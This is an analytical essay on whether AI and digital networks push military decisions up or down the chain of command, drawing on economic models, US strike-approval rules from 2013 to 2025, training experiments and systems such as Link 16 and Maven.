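Whether AI decentralizes a firm may depend on whether the AI can act on its own. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) compares autonomous AI, which can both do the work and give advice, with AI that can only advise. In the paper's model, people differ in how many problems they can solve. The less knowledgeable become workers, and the more knowledgeable become "solvers" who help them. Ide and Talamàs treat having more workers per solver as a sign of decentralization, because a solver can supervise more workers only if they need less help.

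The effect of autonomous AI depends on how much it knows compared with the existing staff. In one example, people's knowledge is spread evenly from none to complete, and helping with one problem takes half of a solver's time. Without AI, the best workers can solve about 76 percent of problems, and the largest span of control is about 8.5. An AI that can solve 42.5 percent of problems reduces that span to about 3.5, while one that can solve 85 percent raises it to about 13.3.

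The weaker AI does routine work cheaply, so the most knowledgeable solvers switch to supervising it. Some of the best human workers then become solvers to replace them, and the people left doing routine work know less and need more help. The stronger AI can be a solver itself, which pushes the least knowledgeable human solvers back into routine work. Workers then know more on average, so each solver can supervise more of them.

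But Ide and Talamàs count AI agents as subordinates. With the stronger AI in this example, the firms with the largest output each consist of one human supervising only AI agents. By their measure these firms are highly decentralized, yet they have no human subordinates to make decisions. The wide spans therefore show that the person at the top gets fewer questions, but not that people lower down have more discretion.

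AI that only advises is closer to AI decision support. In the model, such AI is useful only once it has enough knowledge, and the least knowledgeable workers then take their questions to it instead of a person. Some human solvers return to routine work, and each remaining solver has a wider span. This result is the model's best support for the view that AI moves decisions down, because people doing routine work handle problems they would once have passed to a human superior.

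The result depends on some simplifications. Firms in the model have at most two layers, and workers can ask for help only once, so a worker who consults the AI cannot then take the problem to a manager. In a real organization, workers could do both, and might have to. The model also has no head office that chooses the AI, sets its thresholds or reads its logs.

Ide and Talamàs add that the same AI can be "basic" in a rich economy and "advanced" in a poorer one, because its effect depends on what people already know. The same could apply within one organization. A planning program that adds little to an experienced brigade staff might let a newly commissioned lieutenant handle problems that would otherwise go to a captain.

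### Power to the edge

The best-known military argument for using networks to decentralize predates modern AI. In *Power to the Edge* (2003), the American defense researchers David Alberts and Richard Hayes define the edge as the place where an organization meets its environment, as an army does when it patrols a village. They propose giving people there wide access to information and removing unnecessary constraints on them. Senior commanders would set the purpose, the resources and the rules of engagement. Units would find the information they needed on a shared network and coordinate directly with one another.

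In Garicano's terms, this plan raises *F* by making information easier to get. But it also lowers *h*, because a patrol can use the same network to ask a general, and the general can use it to watch the patrol. Alberts and Hayes's plan therefore depends on organizations changing along with the technology. It also relies on units coordinating directly with each other instead of through headquarters. Bloom and colleagues considered that possibility for firms, but found that internal networks were associated with less local autonomy.

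Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that current AI makes good judgment more valuable. In their account, AI makes prediction easier, so organizations use more of it, but decisions also require judgment about which outcomes matter and how much. For example, a program might estimate a 90 percent chance that a truck carries weapons, but someone still has to decide whether that is enough to justify a strike near a school.

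They argue that AI makes people more important in war, but those people need not be junior. A general could make the judgment once, by setting a rule that forbids strikes near schools when certainty is below 99 percent, and leave subordinates to apply it. The case for deciding locally is strongest where nobody can write an adequate rule in advance. If the lieutenant can see that the school is empty, or that the truck is about to leave, the right decision may depend on facts the rule does not cover.

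### Proposals for AI-supported mission command

Two articles from 2025 apply similar reasoning to mission command. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, argue that AI will "augment" the doctrine rather than replace it. They imagine an infantry company in 2028 whose commander uses drone and satellite data to choose ground that protects its flank. Algorithms propose places to engage the enemy, and platoon leaders refine the proposals and issue their own orders. Eventually, soldiers might give a swarm of drones a goal and limits, much as a commander does with subordinates.

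Mission command works partly because officers have studied the same battles and trained together, so a short order conveys a lot. Jensen and Kwon think machines would need a similar stock of shared examples, which the Army could build by recording decisions in exercises and wargames. They also want every soldier to learn how AI uses data and how an opponent could manipulate it. They warn that new equipment will not be enough without such changes in education, and note that soldiers have few chances to practice tactical decisions with AI.

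In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) propose that units send large amounts of data up, AI organize it, and each unit get back only what it needs. For instance, instead of 40 reports of collapsed bridges, a battalion commander would get one message saying that the main supply route is blocked and recommending another. Matei and Reed want such systems to offer "options, not directives." They cite research on information overload in which extra information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse.

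In Matei and Reed's plan, headquarters has access to everything and tactical units see a selection. This is almost the reverse of *Power to the Edge*, in which units choose what to look at. Commanders and their staffs would first name the three to five questions that matter most to their decisions, and the software would select information to answer them. A platoon might never receive a fact that it needed but that wasn't relevant to those questions. The plan could therefore give subordinates more useful information while widening the gap between what they know and what headquarters knows. In Aghion and Tirole's model, such a gap shifts real authority upward.

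Matei and Reed recognize the danger of micromanagement and call for careful integration to prevent it. But in their fictional opening scene, a Ukrainian captain sees an alert about an enemy column and requests a strike, which follows moments later, and they do not say who approved it. They also cite a simulation by students at the U.S. Military Academy in which AI cut the time from detecting a target to firing from 11 minutes to 7.7. This result does not favor either view, because faster action is compatible with both local and central decisions.

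### When the link fails

Unlike most companies, armed forces face jamming, which gives them a reason to make decisions locally. A unit that cannot reach headquarters has to solve its own problems or leave them unsolved. In Garicano's model, jamming makes *h* so large that asking for help is pointless. Matei and Reed argue that AI is especially useful when networks are weak, because a short summary needs much less bandwidth than raw video. Software that runs on the unit's own equipment could help even when no message gets through.

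Garicano's model also gives a reason for the U.S. Air Force's worry about commanders who depend on a link that may fail. An army with a fast link has less reason to train its junior leaders. In the table's last row, workers with quick access to a manager solve 60 percent of their problems themselves. If the link failed, 40 percent would go unsolved, compared with 20 percent at the starting point.

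Local software would reduce that loss, but headquarters might still make the decision. A drone that follows thresholds set at headquarters before takeoff carries out a central decision even when it has no contact with headquarters. So does a lieutenant ordered to fire whenever the program on his tablet recommends it. Jamming favors delegated judgment only if the unit also has the authority to change the plan and enough knowledge to do so sensibly.

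### When advice becomes instruction

Garicano's *F* includes all the problems workers solve without the manager, whether they work out the answer or copy it from a screen. Suppose that workers with an AI tool handle 90 of every 100 problems themselves. Without the tool, they might have solved 80 of those 90, or only 30. With *h* at 0.1, the manager can serve 100 workers in either case. But in the second case, the workers depend on the tool for 60 of their 90 decisions, and whoever controls the tool has much of the real authority.

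*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, argues that a system can also gain real authority by selecting the options managers see and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off. A battalion commander who gets three ranked routes may choose carefully among them and never learn that a fourth was open. Matei and Reed also cite a warning from Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke that automation bias could put the machine in effective command of a human team.

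This makes it hard to tell whether a decentralized system is working. Matei and Reed would measure trust by how often commanders adopt the AI's recommendations, but adoption rates are as ambiguous as the override rates in retail. They would be easier to interpret if some subordinates recorded their own choice before seeing the recommendation. Comparing their first and final choices would show how often the recommendation changed their minds, and checking those cases would show whether they were right to defer.

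Proponents of decentralization can reply that this sets too high a standard. People have always relied on manuals, maps and specialists without giving up their judgment. A nurse who follows a diagnostic program's suggestion still examines the patient and can notice that something is wrong, whereas a distant physician might have seen only a chart. Without AI advice, a lieutenant might also have to wait for a colonel to decide. And if Goldfarb and Lindsay are right, a person still has to do the hardest part of the decision even when a machine makes the prediction.

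That reply is convincing where subordinates know enough to spot a bad recommendation and have the right to reject it. Matei and Reed's plan has people review alerts and leaves the final decision to commanders, and Jensen and Kwon's training would help soldiers understand how a system reached its recommendation. The reply is weaker where headquarters chooses one model for every unit and penalizes units that depart from it. The competing developers Goldfarb describes would help little there, because subordinates cannot switch to another model.

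Keeping the necessary knowledge is the harder problem. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in a revised version of *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, note that AI stores skills in a form that machines can use but people cannot read. Headquarters can therefore let a branch use an expert's skill without teaching anyone there what the expert knows. According to Xu and colleagues, people can check AI's output only within their own area of expertise. Yet in their model, a firm that uses AI to extend its workers' abilities saves money by hiring less knowledgeable workers. The firm may then leave more decisions to people less able to question the AI's advice.

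## The case that institutions, not technology, decide who decides

The arguments for centralizing and for delegating both start from what a new technology makes easier. Many historians and political scientists who study war start from the organization instead. In their view, technology makes central control possible, but politics, trust, training and fear of blame determine whether anyone uses it that way. If they are right, two armies could buy the same AI, and one could centralize decisions while the other delegates them.

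### How much information an army needs

The military historian Martin van Creveld, in *Command in War* (1985), describes the history of command as a search for certainty about the enemy, the terrain and one's own troops. An organization that has too little information for its task can gather and process more, or it can reduce how much it needs by dividing the task among units that can each handle their part alone. Van Creveld thinks dividing the task has usually worked better, although better communications make it tempting to gather more information instead.

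In the First World War, the British and German armies had nearly the same technology but controlled their attacks differently. On the Somme in 1916, British commanders ran their attack to a detailed timetable and stayed well behind the front, communicating by telephone. In spring 1918, the Germans had similar telephones but let assault units look for weak points and push on without waiting for orders.

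In Vietnam, American commanders used helicopters as observation posts. A company commander in a firefight might have his battalion commander circling above him and the brigade commander circling higher, both asking questions and giving advice. Headquarters also asked for more reports as they became easier to send, and soon had more than it could process. A headquarters that can process more with AI may likewise ask for more, and its staff could end up as overloaded as before.

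Vietnam is a difficult case for van Creveld because commanders had helicopters and did intervene. He puts much of the blame on organization, including a Pentagon that had centralized its own management and forces so specialized that their parts needed constant coordination. That may be right, but someone who thinks technology drives centralization could cite the same helicopters. Van Creveld mainly explains which armies command well. Armies don't always choose the arrangement that works best, so his history is better evidence that they have a choice than of how they make it.

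Jon Lindsay, who wrote with Goldfarb on prediction and judgment, gives a more exact account of when each arrangement works. In *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020), he argues that information systems help armed forces only when the organization suits the problem. Some problems have a few well-defined elements, while others are ambiguous and keep changing. An organization can regulate its units closely or let them organize themselves.

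| | Closely regulated units | Self-organizing units |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined problem | "Managed" practice, performs well | "Problematic" practice, performs badly |
| Ambiguous, changing problem | "Insulated" practice, performs badly | "Adaptive" practice, performs well |

Britain's air defense in 1940 is Lindsay's example of managed practice. The problem was fairly simple, since German bombers had to cross the sea to reach their targets. Radar stations and observers reported to central rooms, controllers on the ground sent squadrons toward the bombers, and the pilots took over once they saw the enemy. By contrast, General Franks's electronic map of Iraq, which omitted the irregular groups his troops were fighting, would count as insulated practice.

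The same network could support any of Lindsay's four arrangements. But Lindsay, like van Creveld, explains how well armies perform. An army can keep regulating its units closely for years in an ambiguous war, and the four arrangements do not explain why it would.

### Four sets of rules for one kind of strike

A better test is a case where authority moved while the technology stayed roughly constant. American counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones come close. By 2013 the United States already had armed drones, and officials in Washington could follow their operations by satellite link. Since then, presidents have twice replaced the rules on who must approve a strike, then restored an older set.

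Approval of strikes in Yemen and Somalia was already highly centralized before 2013. According to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, a leaked study of strikes there in 2011 and 2012 listed seven decision-makers, including the president, who all had to approve an operation, and one dissent stopped it.

The Obama administration formalized the process in *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013). The president approved an operational plan that set the objectives, the duration and the aircraft or other means of attack. Within that plan, the head of the agency proposing a strike could approve the killing of a named person if the other relevant department heads all agreed and the president knew of it. The agency head could not delegate this power. If the department heads disagreed, or if the target was an American, the president decided.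 Except in extraordinary circumstances, a strike required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be injured or killed.

Before a name reached the agency head, it went through the agency's lawyers, an intelligence assessment, a group of counterterrorism officials and a committee of deputy department heads. Most of these steps concern law and policy, so better video does little to shorten them. AI might draft the files faster, but the departments would still have to agree.

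President Trump's first administration moved authority down with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), which aimed to give agency heads more power. An agency could propose a whole campaign, including how far down the power to approve strikes would go. The president had to approve the proposal if it targeted a terrorist group not already on the list, or in some other cases that are partly redacted in the public text. Otherwise the deputies could approve it.

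The 2017 rules still required near certainty that non-combatants would not be harmed, but they let agencies propose exceptions. The rules for certain countries often required only "reasonable certainty" that adult civilian men would not be harmed, according to a New York Times report quoted in Salon (2021). Just Security's *The Biden Drone Playbook* adds that the 2017 rules also loosened the standard for confirming that the target was there.

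After President Biden took office in January 2021, strikes outside Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq needed White House approval again. According to The Defense Post, a Pentagon spokesman said this would give the president "full visibility on proposed significant actions." That reason does not involve any new ability to judge targets from Washington.

In October 2022, the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* seemed to make the arrangement permanent. The president had to approve the plan for each country, every named target and any exception. Agencies could then strike a person on the approved list without asking again, normally until the next annual review. The memorandum, which did not cover self-defense, required near certainty about the target's identity and the safety of non-combatants.

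Before the text of the 2022 memorandum became public, Just Security described the new policy as largely a return to the 2013 rules. That is accurate for civilian harm, but the memorandum was more centralized because only the president could approve a name, whereas the 2013 rules let an agency head do so if everyone agreed.

President Trump rescinded the memorandum on January 30, 2025, and reinstated the 2017 rules. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) confirms that they have applied since. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive giving U.S. Africa Command more freedom to choose targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* reports that commanders no longer needed case-by-case approval from Washington. CBS News could not establish whether other commands had received the same directive.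 A White House spokesman told the Washington Examiner that the administration would not let "Biden-era bureaucracy" hold back its forces (*Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes*, 2025).

| Rules | Who approved a strike on a named person | Standard for civilian harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 guidance | Agency head if department heads agreed and the president knew; otherwise the president | Near certainty of none |
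| 2017 rules | Whoever the approved campaign proposal named | Near certainty of none, with exceptions; reportedly lower for adult men in some countries |
| 2022 memorandum | President approved the name, then agencies could strike | Near certainty of none, unless the president approved an exception |
| Since January 2025 | 2017 rules again, with more freedom for Africa Command | 2017 standard again |

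It is hard to establish how closely commanders now follow the civilian-harm standard. A senior defense official told CBS News that the looser process raised the risk of civilian casualties. *The Assessment Gap in U.S. Counter-Terrorism Strikes* (Loucks, 2026) notes that Africa Command reported that one strike in January 2024 had killed six militants and harmed no civilians. By March 2025, the command had cut the detail in such a report to a single line. The Pentagon has also missed its annual report to Congress on civilian casualties three years in a row.

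### What the sequence can prove

Drones, sensors and data links improved steadily over these years, so their improvement cannot explain why authority moved down in 2017, up in 2021 and 2022, and down again in 2025. Changes of president fit the timing much better.

Workload is a more serious rival explanation. Just Security notes that just over a year after issuing the 2013 guidance, the Obama administration began a large campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria and decided that the guidance would not apply there. It later exempted parts of Libya. Senior officials can examine every name when there are few strikes, but not in a large air campaign. This limit resembles *K*, the number of units headquarters can process in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, and AI could raise it. Still, the number of strikes cannot have changed enough in ten days to explain the January 2025 decision.

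Authority also moved within a narrow range. It shifted back and forth between the president, agency heads and regional commanders, all of them far from the target. None of them could have judged an individual in rural Somalia without modern surveillance and communications. Political decisions therefore settled which option to use among those that technology had already created, and a sequence that starts in 2013 cannot show how those options came about.

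The rules also record only formal authority. If a president accepts nearly every name on the list, the officials who compile it have much of the real authority, whichever rules are in force.

### Blame can move a decision either way

Another American campaign shows how responsibility affects who decides. Since September 2025, U.S. forces in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific have attacked boats that the government says carry drugs. The White House lists these strikes separately and says the president ordered them under his constitutional powers.

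Hegseth decided on the first strikes himself. He explained that any leader would want to "own that responsibility" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The four-star general Singer describes gave nearly the same reason for choosing the size of a bomb himself.

In the attack of September 2, 2025, a second strike killed two survivors on a burning boat. Hegseth said that he had watched the first strike live but had left for another meeting before the second. According to *From Denial to Defiance* (2025), the administration said that Admiral Frank Bradley had approved the second strike under authority that Hegseth had delegated. Michigan Public (2025) called the White House's account of who gave each order confusing and noted that the details mattered because some members of Congress thought the orders might be illegal, which could expose service members to prosecution.

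By the following summer, the official account placed the decision lower in the chain of command. U.S. Southern Command's *Lethal Kinetic Strike, August 23, 2026* (2026) announces an attack carried out at the direction of its own commander, General Francis Donovan. Ceder's *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (2026) reports that the campaign was still going on at the end of November, when a strike killed six people.

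Within a year, under the same president and defense secretary, the person publicly named as the decision-maker changed from the secretary to a regional commander. But a press release is weak evidence of whose consent a strike needed. Statements made after a scandal are weaker still, because superiors then have a reason to emphasize that they had delegated the decision. Fear of blame can lead a leader to take over a decision, as Singer found, or to make sure that someone else is named as having made it.

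### Rulers who fear their own officers

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge explains in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) why some governments centralize command even when it makes them lose battles. A ruler who fears a coup more than an invasion does not want officers who can act on their own initiative or coordinate with one another. He promotes them for loyalty, restricts realistic training, limits communication between units and insists on approving their movements. These measures make a coup harder, but they also make the army worse at fighting.

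Talmadge compares North and South Vietnam. South Vietnam had plenty of American equipment, but its leaders feared their own generals and kept tight control over most of the army. North Vietnam's leaders had less to fear from their generals and could let them train hard and use their judgment. She also examines Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s. After serious defeats, Saddam Hussein relaxed the restrictions on some of his units, which fought much better by 1988. The threat to the regime, more than any new equipment, changed how Iraq's army made decisions. Command habits can also outlast the fears that produced them, as Soviet-style command has in parts of the Russian and Ukrainian armies.

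AI could help such a ruler monitor his officers' messages and movements, making tight control easier. But a ruler who can detect a plot early may also feel safer letting officers run their own battles. Talmadge's argument implies that the ruler will consider his own safety before either possibility, so the same software could have opposite effects in two dictatorships.

China is the most important current case. The People's Liberation Army serves the Communist Party, and its commanders share authority with political commissars and party committees. Chinese military writers expect AI to transform command. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes their idea that combat may eventually become too fast for humans to follow. Chinese military media have also criticized officers for the "five incapables," which include being unable to judge a situation, understand a superior's intent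 or make operational decisions. Leaders who doubt their officers' abilities could use AI to train them or to rely on them less.

Outside analysts doubt that the Chinese Communist Party would accept much more initiative from junior officers. Larry Wortzel's *The PLA and Mission Command* (2024) asks whether party control is too rigid for mission command to work in the PLA. Timothy Heath, in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* (2025), argues that the PLA's main purpose is still to keep the party in power. If Heath is right, a system that gave battalion commanders more independence could meet resistance even if it performed well in exercises. But China has not fought a major war since 1979. Its military publications show what their writers want or fear, so they are poor evidence of how its officers would use AI in combat.

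### Differences between armies and drift over time

All of this evidence concerns differences between armies or between successive leaders, so it does not show whether technology is slowly pushing every organization in the same direction. If central control becomes easier everywhere, organizations could centralize on average even while institutions still explain why some are more centralized than others.

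Suppose headquarters makes 20, 40 and 60 percent of a certain kind of decision in three armies, and all three then acquire the same AI. The invented figures below show two possible results.

| | Before | After, if all drift upward | After, if AI amplifies existing habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army that delegates | 20% | 35% | 10% |
| Army in between | 40% | 55% | 40% |
| Army that centralizes | 60% | 75% | 70% |
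| Average | 40% | 55% | 40% |

In the middle column of results, every army has centralized by 15 percentage points, but the gaps between them are unchanged. A researcher who compared the three armies only after they had the AI would find that institutions explained all the differences, and would miss the shared shift toward centralization. In the last column, AI has a large effect on two of the armies but doesn't change the average. That result would best support the institutional view, since each army would have used the technology to do more of what it already preferred.

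Comparing the strike rules of presidents from the same party gives a rough check for drift. Obama's rules let an agency head approve a named target if support was unanimous, while Biden's required the president's approval in every case. Between Trump's first term and his second, the written rules stayed the same, and the directive to Africa Command gave commanders more freedom. These two comparisons cover only about a decade and cannot settle the matter, but they show no consistent movement upward. Drift might be visible only over a much longer period, for example in the lowest rank that could order an air strike in 1944, 1991 and 2026. Even then, the trend would probably not be simple, since Singer's corporal can call in strikes that once took a colonel.

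The best evidence would come from similar units that receive the same AI system at different times. The schedule would have to depend on something unrelated to what commanders want, such as factory deliveries, because commanders who already want more control may ask for the system first. If decisions moved up the chain of command soon after each delivery, under the same commanders and rules, technology would be the likely cause. If they moved up only when a leader, a law or a scandal changed the rules, the case for the institutional view would be stronger.

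The institutional view also has to yield predictions. After the event, fear of blame can explain both why Hegseth made a decision himself and why he delegated one, so neither choice is evidence for the institutional view. Talmadge's theory is easier to test, because a researcher can judge how serious a coup threat a ruler faces before looking at how the army makes its decisions.

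## What military networks and headquarters AI have done to command

In the 1990s and 2000s the American military gave some units new digital data links before others, and researchers compared the results. This is the closest armies have come to an experiment on this question. Most of the older evidence on communications and command is anecdotal.

During the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln spent many hours in the War Department's telegraph office, questioning and prodding his generals by wire. After he put Ulysses Grant in charge of the Union armies in 1864, he mostly left the campaigns to Grant, though the telegraph worked as well as before. A century later, President Lyndon Johnson and a few advisers picked bombing targets in North Vietnam at regular Tuesday lunches, partly because they feared drawing China into the war. Johnson gave his commander in South Vietnam much more freedom over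 the ground war. But brigade and battalion commanders there still circled above their companies in the helicopters van Creveld describes.

Better communications made these interventions possible, but leaders intervened selectively, when they distrusted a subordinate or feared the consequences of a mistake. Historians also tend to remember interventions better than occasions when a leader could have intervened and didn't, so these cases can't show how often a new technology moved decisions up the chain of command.

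### The promise of self-organizing units

Network-centric warfare was a program to use networks to decentralize command. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and the defense analyst John Garstka popularized the idea in 1998, and Cebrowski later ran a Pentagon office that promoted it. They expected networks to help units share information and form a common picture of the battle. The units could then "self-synchronize," or coordinate without waiting for orders, and would fight better as a result. *Power to the Edge* concluded that authority should move down along with the information.

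A study can confirm the beginning and end of that chain without testing the middle. Networked units that share more information and win more often may have organized themselves, or their commander may have directed them better.

Early supporters pointed to Afghanistan in 2001, where special forces on the ground shared precise information with aircraft overhead. AFCEA attributed the advantage to the links between existing forces, since the aircraft were not new. In Iraq in 2003, commanders had a better picture of their own troops than ever before. But Garstka told AFCEA that they had a much less clear picture of where the enemy was, partly because friendly and enemy forces were shown on different networks. A headquarters in that position can see that a unit has stopped more easily than why, as General Franks's mistake showed.

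### Fighter pilots with and without Link 16

The largest comparison comes from air combat. Link 16 is a radio data link that shows each pilot the aircraft that others in the group have detected. In the mid-1990s the U.S. Air Force flew more than 12,000 training sorties to compare F-15 fighters that had Link 16 and voice radio with F-15s that had voice radio alone. *Air-to-Air Combat With and Without Link 16* (2005), by the research organization RAND, analyzes the results. The mock battles ranged from two F-15s against two opponents to eight against sixteen. In every battle, an AWACS radar aircraft guided the F-15s, and the opponents had only voice radio.

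| | Opponents shot down per F-15 lost, voice only | With Link 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 |

Link 16 improved the ratio by a factor of about 2.6 in both conditions. RAND attributes this in part to the slowness of speech. Pilots and controllers could pass at most about three position reports every ten seconds by voice, and each pilot had to build a mental map from them while listening for the next. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, each of which can carry one aircraft's position.

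With voice radio, the wingman, the junior pilot in a pair, spent nearly all his time following the situation and guarding against attack while the flight leader chose targets. Link 16 saved him enough time to choose and attack targets too. Pilots using Link 16 also set ambushes, for example by chasing an opponent toward other F-15s that had switched off their radars.

RAND's study is good evidence that a network can help people lower down decide more. But the data from the 12,000 sorties cover only performance. The account of who chose targets comes from formal interviews with two pilots and discussions with four others, and RAND had no data on how pilots made decisions during the fights. The comparison also didn't include a distant general who might have wanted to intervene, so it shows what pilots can do with a shared picture when their superiors leave them alone.

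### The Stryker brigade

RAND's companion study, also from 2005, examined the Army's first Stryker brigade, an infantry force with wheeled armored vehicles and digital command systems. It compared the brigade's attack on a mock town in a training exercise with the usual performance of light infantry brigades that had little digital equipment. The quality of the information available to commanders was about 80 percent on RAND's scale in the Stryker brigade, compared with about 10 percent in the light brigades. A key command decision took 3 hours instead of 24. The Stryker brigade suffered about one casualty for each one it inflicted, while light brigades typically suffered ten.

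The Stryker brigade also had different vehicles and a different organization, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the network alone. These measures also do not show who made the decisions. A brigade commander who needs 3 hours instead of 24 might use the extra time to direct each company more closely, or might give the companies their task 21 hours earlier and let them plan the rest.

The systems also performed less well in war. Nextgov's *A rough ride for battlefield systems* (2005) describes a leaked Army report on the first Stryker brigade's time in Iraq, which found problems with the command systems' speed, maintenance, overheating and ability to work together. RAND (2007) then compared two Stryker brigades with the 101st Airborne Division, which had only limited digital communications, in the same part of northern Iraq between 2003 and 2005. Studying units at war made the comparison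 more realistic, but the units served there at different times while the insurgency was changing. RAND again asked whether networks gave units better information and made them more effective, so the study does not show who used the information to make decisions.

### Teams without a boss

Laboratory experiments can vary a team's structure directly. In the computer game ELICIT, 17 players try to work out who will carry out a fictional terrorist attack, on what target, where, and when. Each player gets four clues over ten minutes, and nobody can solve the problem alone.

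In the hierarchical version, one leader supervises four team leaders, who each have three subordinates. Each team handles one of the four questions and can see only the clues posted about it, while the overall leader can see everything. In the "edge" version, named after Alberts and Hayes's idea, everyone can see and post everything.

*Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations* (Leweling and Nissen, 2007) reports that edge teams did better on some measures but learned more erratically. Teams that changed from a hierarchy to an edge structure did as well as before or better. Teams that changed the other way did worse at first and then recovered. If the same happened in an army, a commander who took back delegated decisions in the middle of a battle would temporarily worsen its performance when it mattered most.

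The advantage of edge teams also depends on trust. Powley and Nissen (2009), in *Trust-Mistrust as a Design Contingency*, ran the game with 136 graduate students, who were military officers and government employees. They told some players that their teammates were capable and shared information freely, and warned others about moles and free riders. Edge teams were faster and more accurate than hierarchies when trust was high, but slower and about equally accurate when it was low.

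Those results are less certain than the sample size suggests, because the statistical analysis treats the 136 players' scores as independent even though they worked in only eight teams. One unusually good or bad team could have a large effect. More importantly, Powley and Nissen measured how well each structure spread information, and their game had no shared decision that a leader could take over. In both structures, each player could submit an answer, and nobody's answer bound anyone else.

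Stanton, Walker and Sorensen, in *Phase Space Shifts in Command Structures in Networked Systems*, came closer to measuring who was in charge. They used message records from ELICIT experiments at seven sites in several countries to reconstruct who messaged whom. Edge players could contact anyone, yet their teams tended to form a star, with messages flowing through a central player. At five of the seven sites, edge teams were more star-like than the official hierarchies, and at the other two there was little difference.

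Stanton and colleagues attribute this to the task. ELICIT has one correct answer, and collecting the clues in one place is an efficient way to find it. They suggest that a problem that kept changing might produce a different structure. They estimated decision rights from message patterns, but a player who relays messages may not be making decisions. Still, in Aghion and Tirole's model the best-informed person often has real authority, so removing the formal leader may only let a new one emerge.

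### Headquarters intervenes on Takur Ghar

Unlike these comparisons, Operation Anaconda, in March 2002, included a remote headquarters that could take over. American and Afghan forces were attacking al-Qaeda and Taliban fighters in the Shahikot Valley in eastern Afghanistan. Lieutenant Colonel Pete Blaber, working from a base near the valley, had sent small reconnaissance teams into the mountains beforehand and knew the area well.

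Sean Naylor's history of the battle, *Not a Good Day to Die* (2005), describes how more senior special operations commanders brought in additional teams and moved control from Blaber to headquarters farther from the fighting. One team of Navy SEALs tried to land on the peak of Takur Ghar, where enemy fighters were waiting. One SEAL fell from the damaged helicopter, and the others went back for him. A helicopter carrying Army Rangers then flew to the same peak because no one aboard knew that the SEALs had already moved off it. Enemy fire brought the helicopter down, and seven Americans died on the mountain.

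A Predator drone was sending live video to several headquarters, but radio contact with the troops was unreliable. Commanders could see part of the fight but could not give the Rangers the information they most needed. Major General Franklin Hagenbeck, who commanded the conventional ground forces, later complained that staffs at higher headquarters watched the video and called his staff with questions and suggestions.

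Unlike the RAND studies, accounts of Anaconda record who took decisions from whom, but they can't show that the network caused those shifts in control. The special operations force had its own chain of command, separate from Hagenbeck's, and rivalry between units might have taken control away from Blaber even without video. Some of the deaths resulted from radio failures that could have occurred under any commander. The case is strong evidence that a distant headquarters can mistake a live picture for an adequate understanding, but it is only one battle.

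### The Maven Smart System

The networks of the 2000s mostly carried information for people to interpret. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, also does some of the interpreting. It combines satellite and drone imagery, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units and other data. It can show an artillery officer at a corps headquarters the likely threats, the order in which to attack them and the units best placed to do so. Once a person approves a target, Maven can send the order directly to the system that controls the guns.

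*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) traces Maven's spread through the American military. The XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with the system in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022 Maven was central to the corps's targeting, and by 2025 the system had 20,000 active users. By early 2026 every combatant command had licenses. These top-level headquarters each direct American forces in one region or for one worldwide function. Having a license means a headquarters can use Maven, but doesn't indicate how much it relies on the system.

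Some of these headquarters want to use Maven for much more than targeting. In *Modernizing Military Decision-Making*, Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse (2025) describe the plans of U.S. European Command, where they work. Its staff has connected more than 150 live data sources and turned a planning tool called the decision support matrix into software. The matrix lists conditions that should prompt a decision. For example, if an enemy masses troops on an ally's border and moves its landing ships, the commander may need to decide whether to send airborne troops. Staff officers used to track these conditions by hand in PowerPoint.

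Live data could shift authority from subordinates to their headquarters even if the rules stay the same. Subordinates who write reports get some of their authority from choosing what to include and how to explain it. European Command now wants live data to be its standard, which would let its staff see a unit's supplies or position before the unit's commander has explained them.

Quinn and colleagues also propose that once a commander approves a plan, AI should issue follow-on orders to subordinate units and adjust their supplies. Detailed orders take staff time to write, which has limited how much detail a headquarters could impose. Software that writes them in seconds would weaken that limit. A commander committed to mission command could still send only a short statement of purpose, but would have to choose to do so.

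### Twenty people in place of 2,000

The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco accept the figure and use it as a benchmark for what AI could do elsewhere. Quinn and colleagues describe the evidence as experiments that reproduced the capability of a 2,000-person cell. An experiment and an invasion put different demands on a staff, so the 100-to-1 ratio does not measure the effect of the software alone. Even a much smaller saving in staff would change how an army could organize its targeting.

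The software makes two arrangements easier. An army could keep one team of 20 beside the corps commander, who could discuss targets with the whole team in one room and follow more targets personally. Or it could divide the original 2,000 people into 100 teams and assign them to much lower units. A brigade could then do analysis that once required a corps, as Jensen and Kwon hope will happen with smaller units.

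A smaller team also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake. If an army considers 1,000 targets a day and assigns one person to each, a staff of 2,000 would have at most one target per person, while a staff of 20 would have 50 each, or about 14 minutes per target in a 12-hour shift. The smaller staff may formally approve every strike while relying on the software for most of what they know about it.

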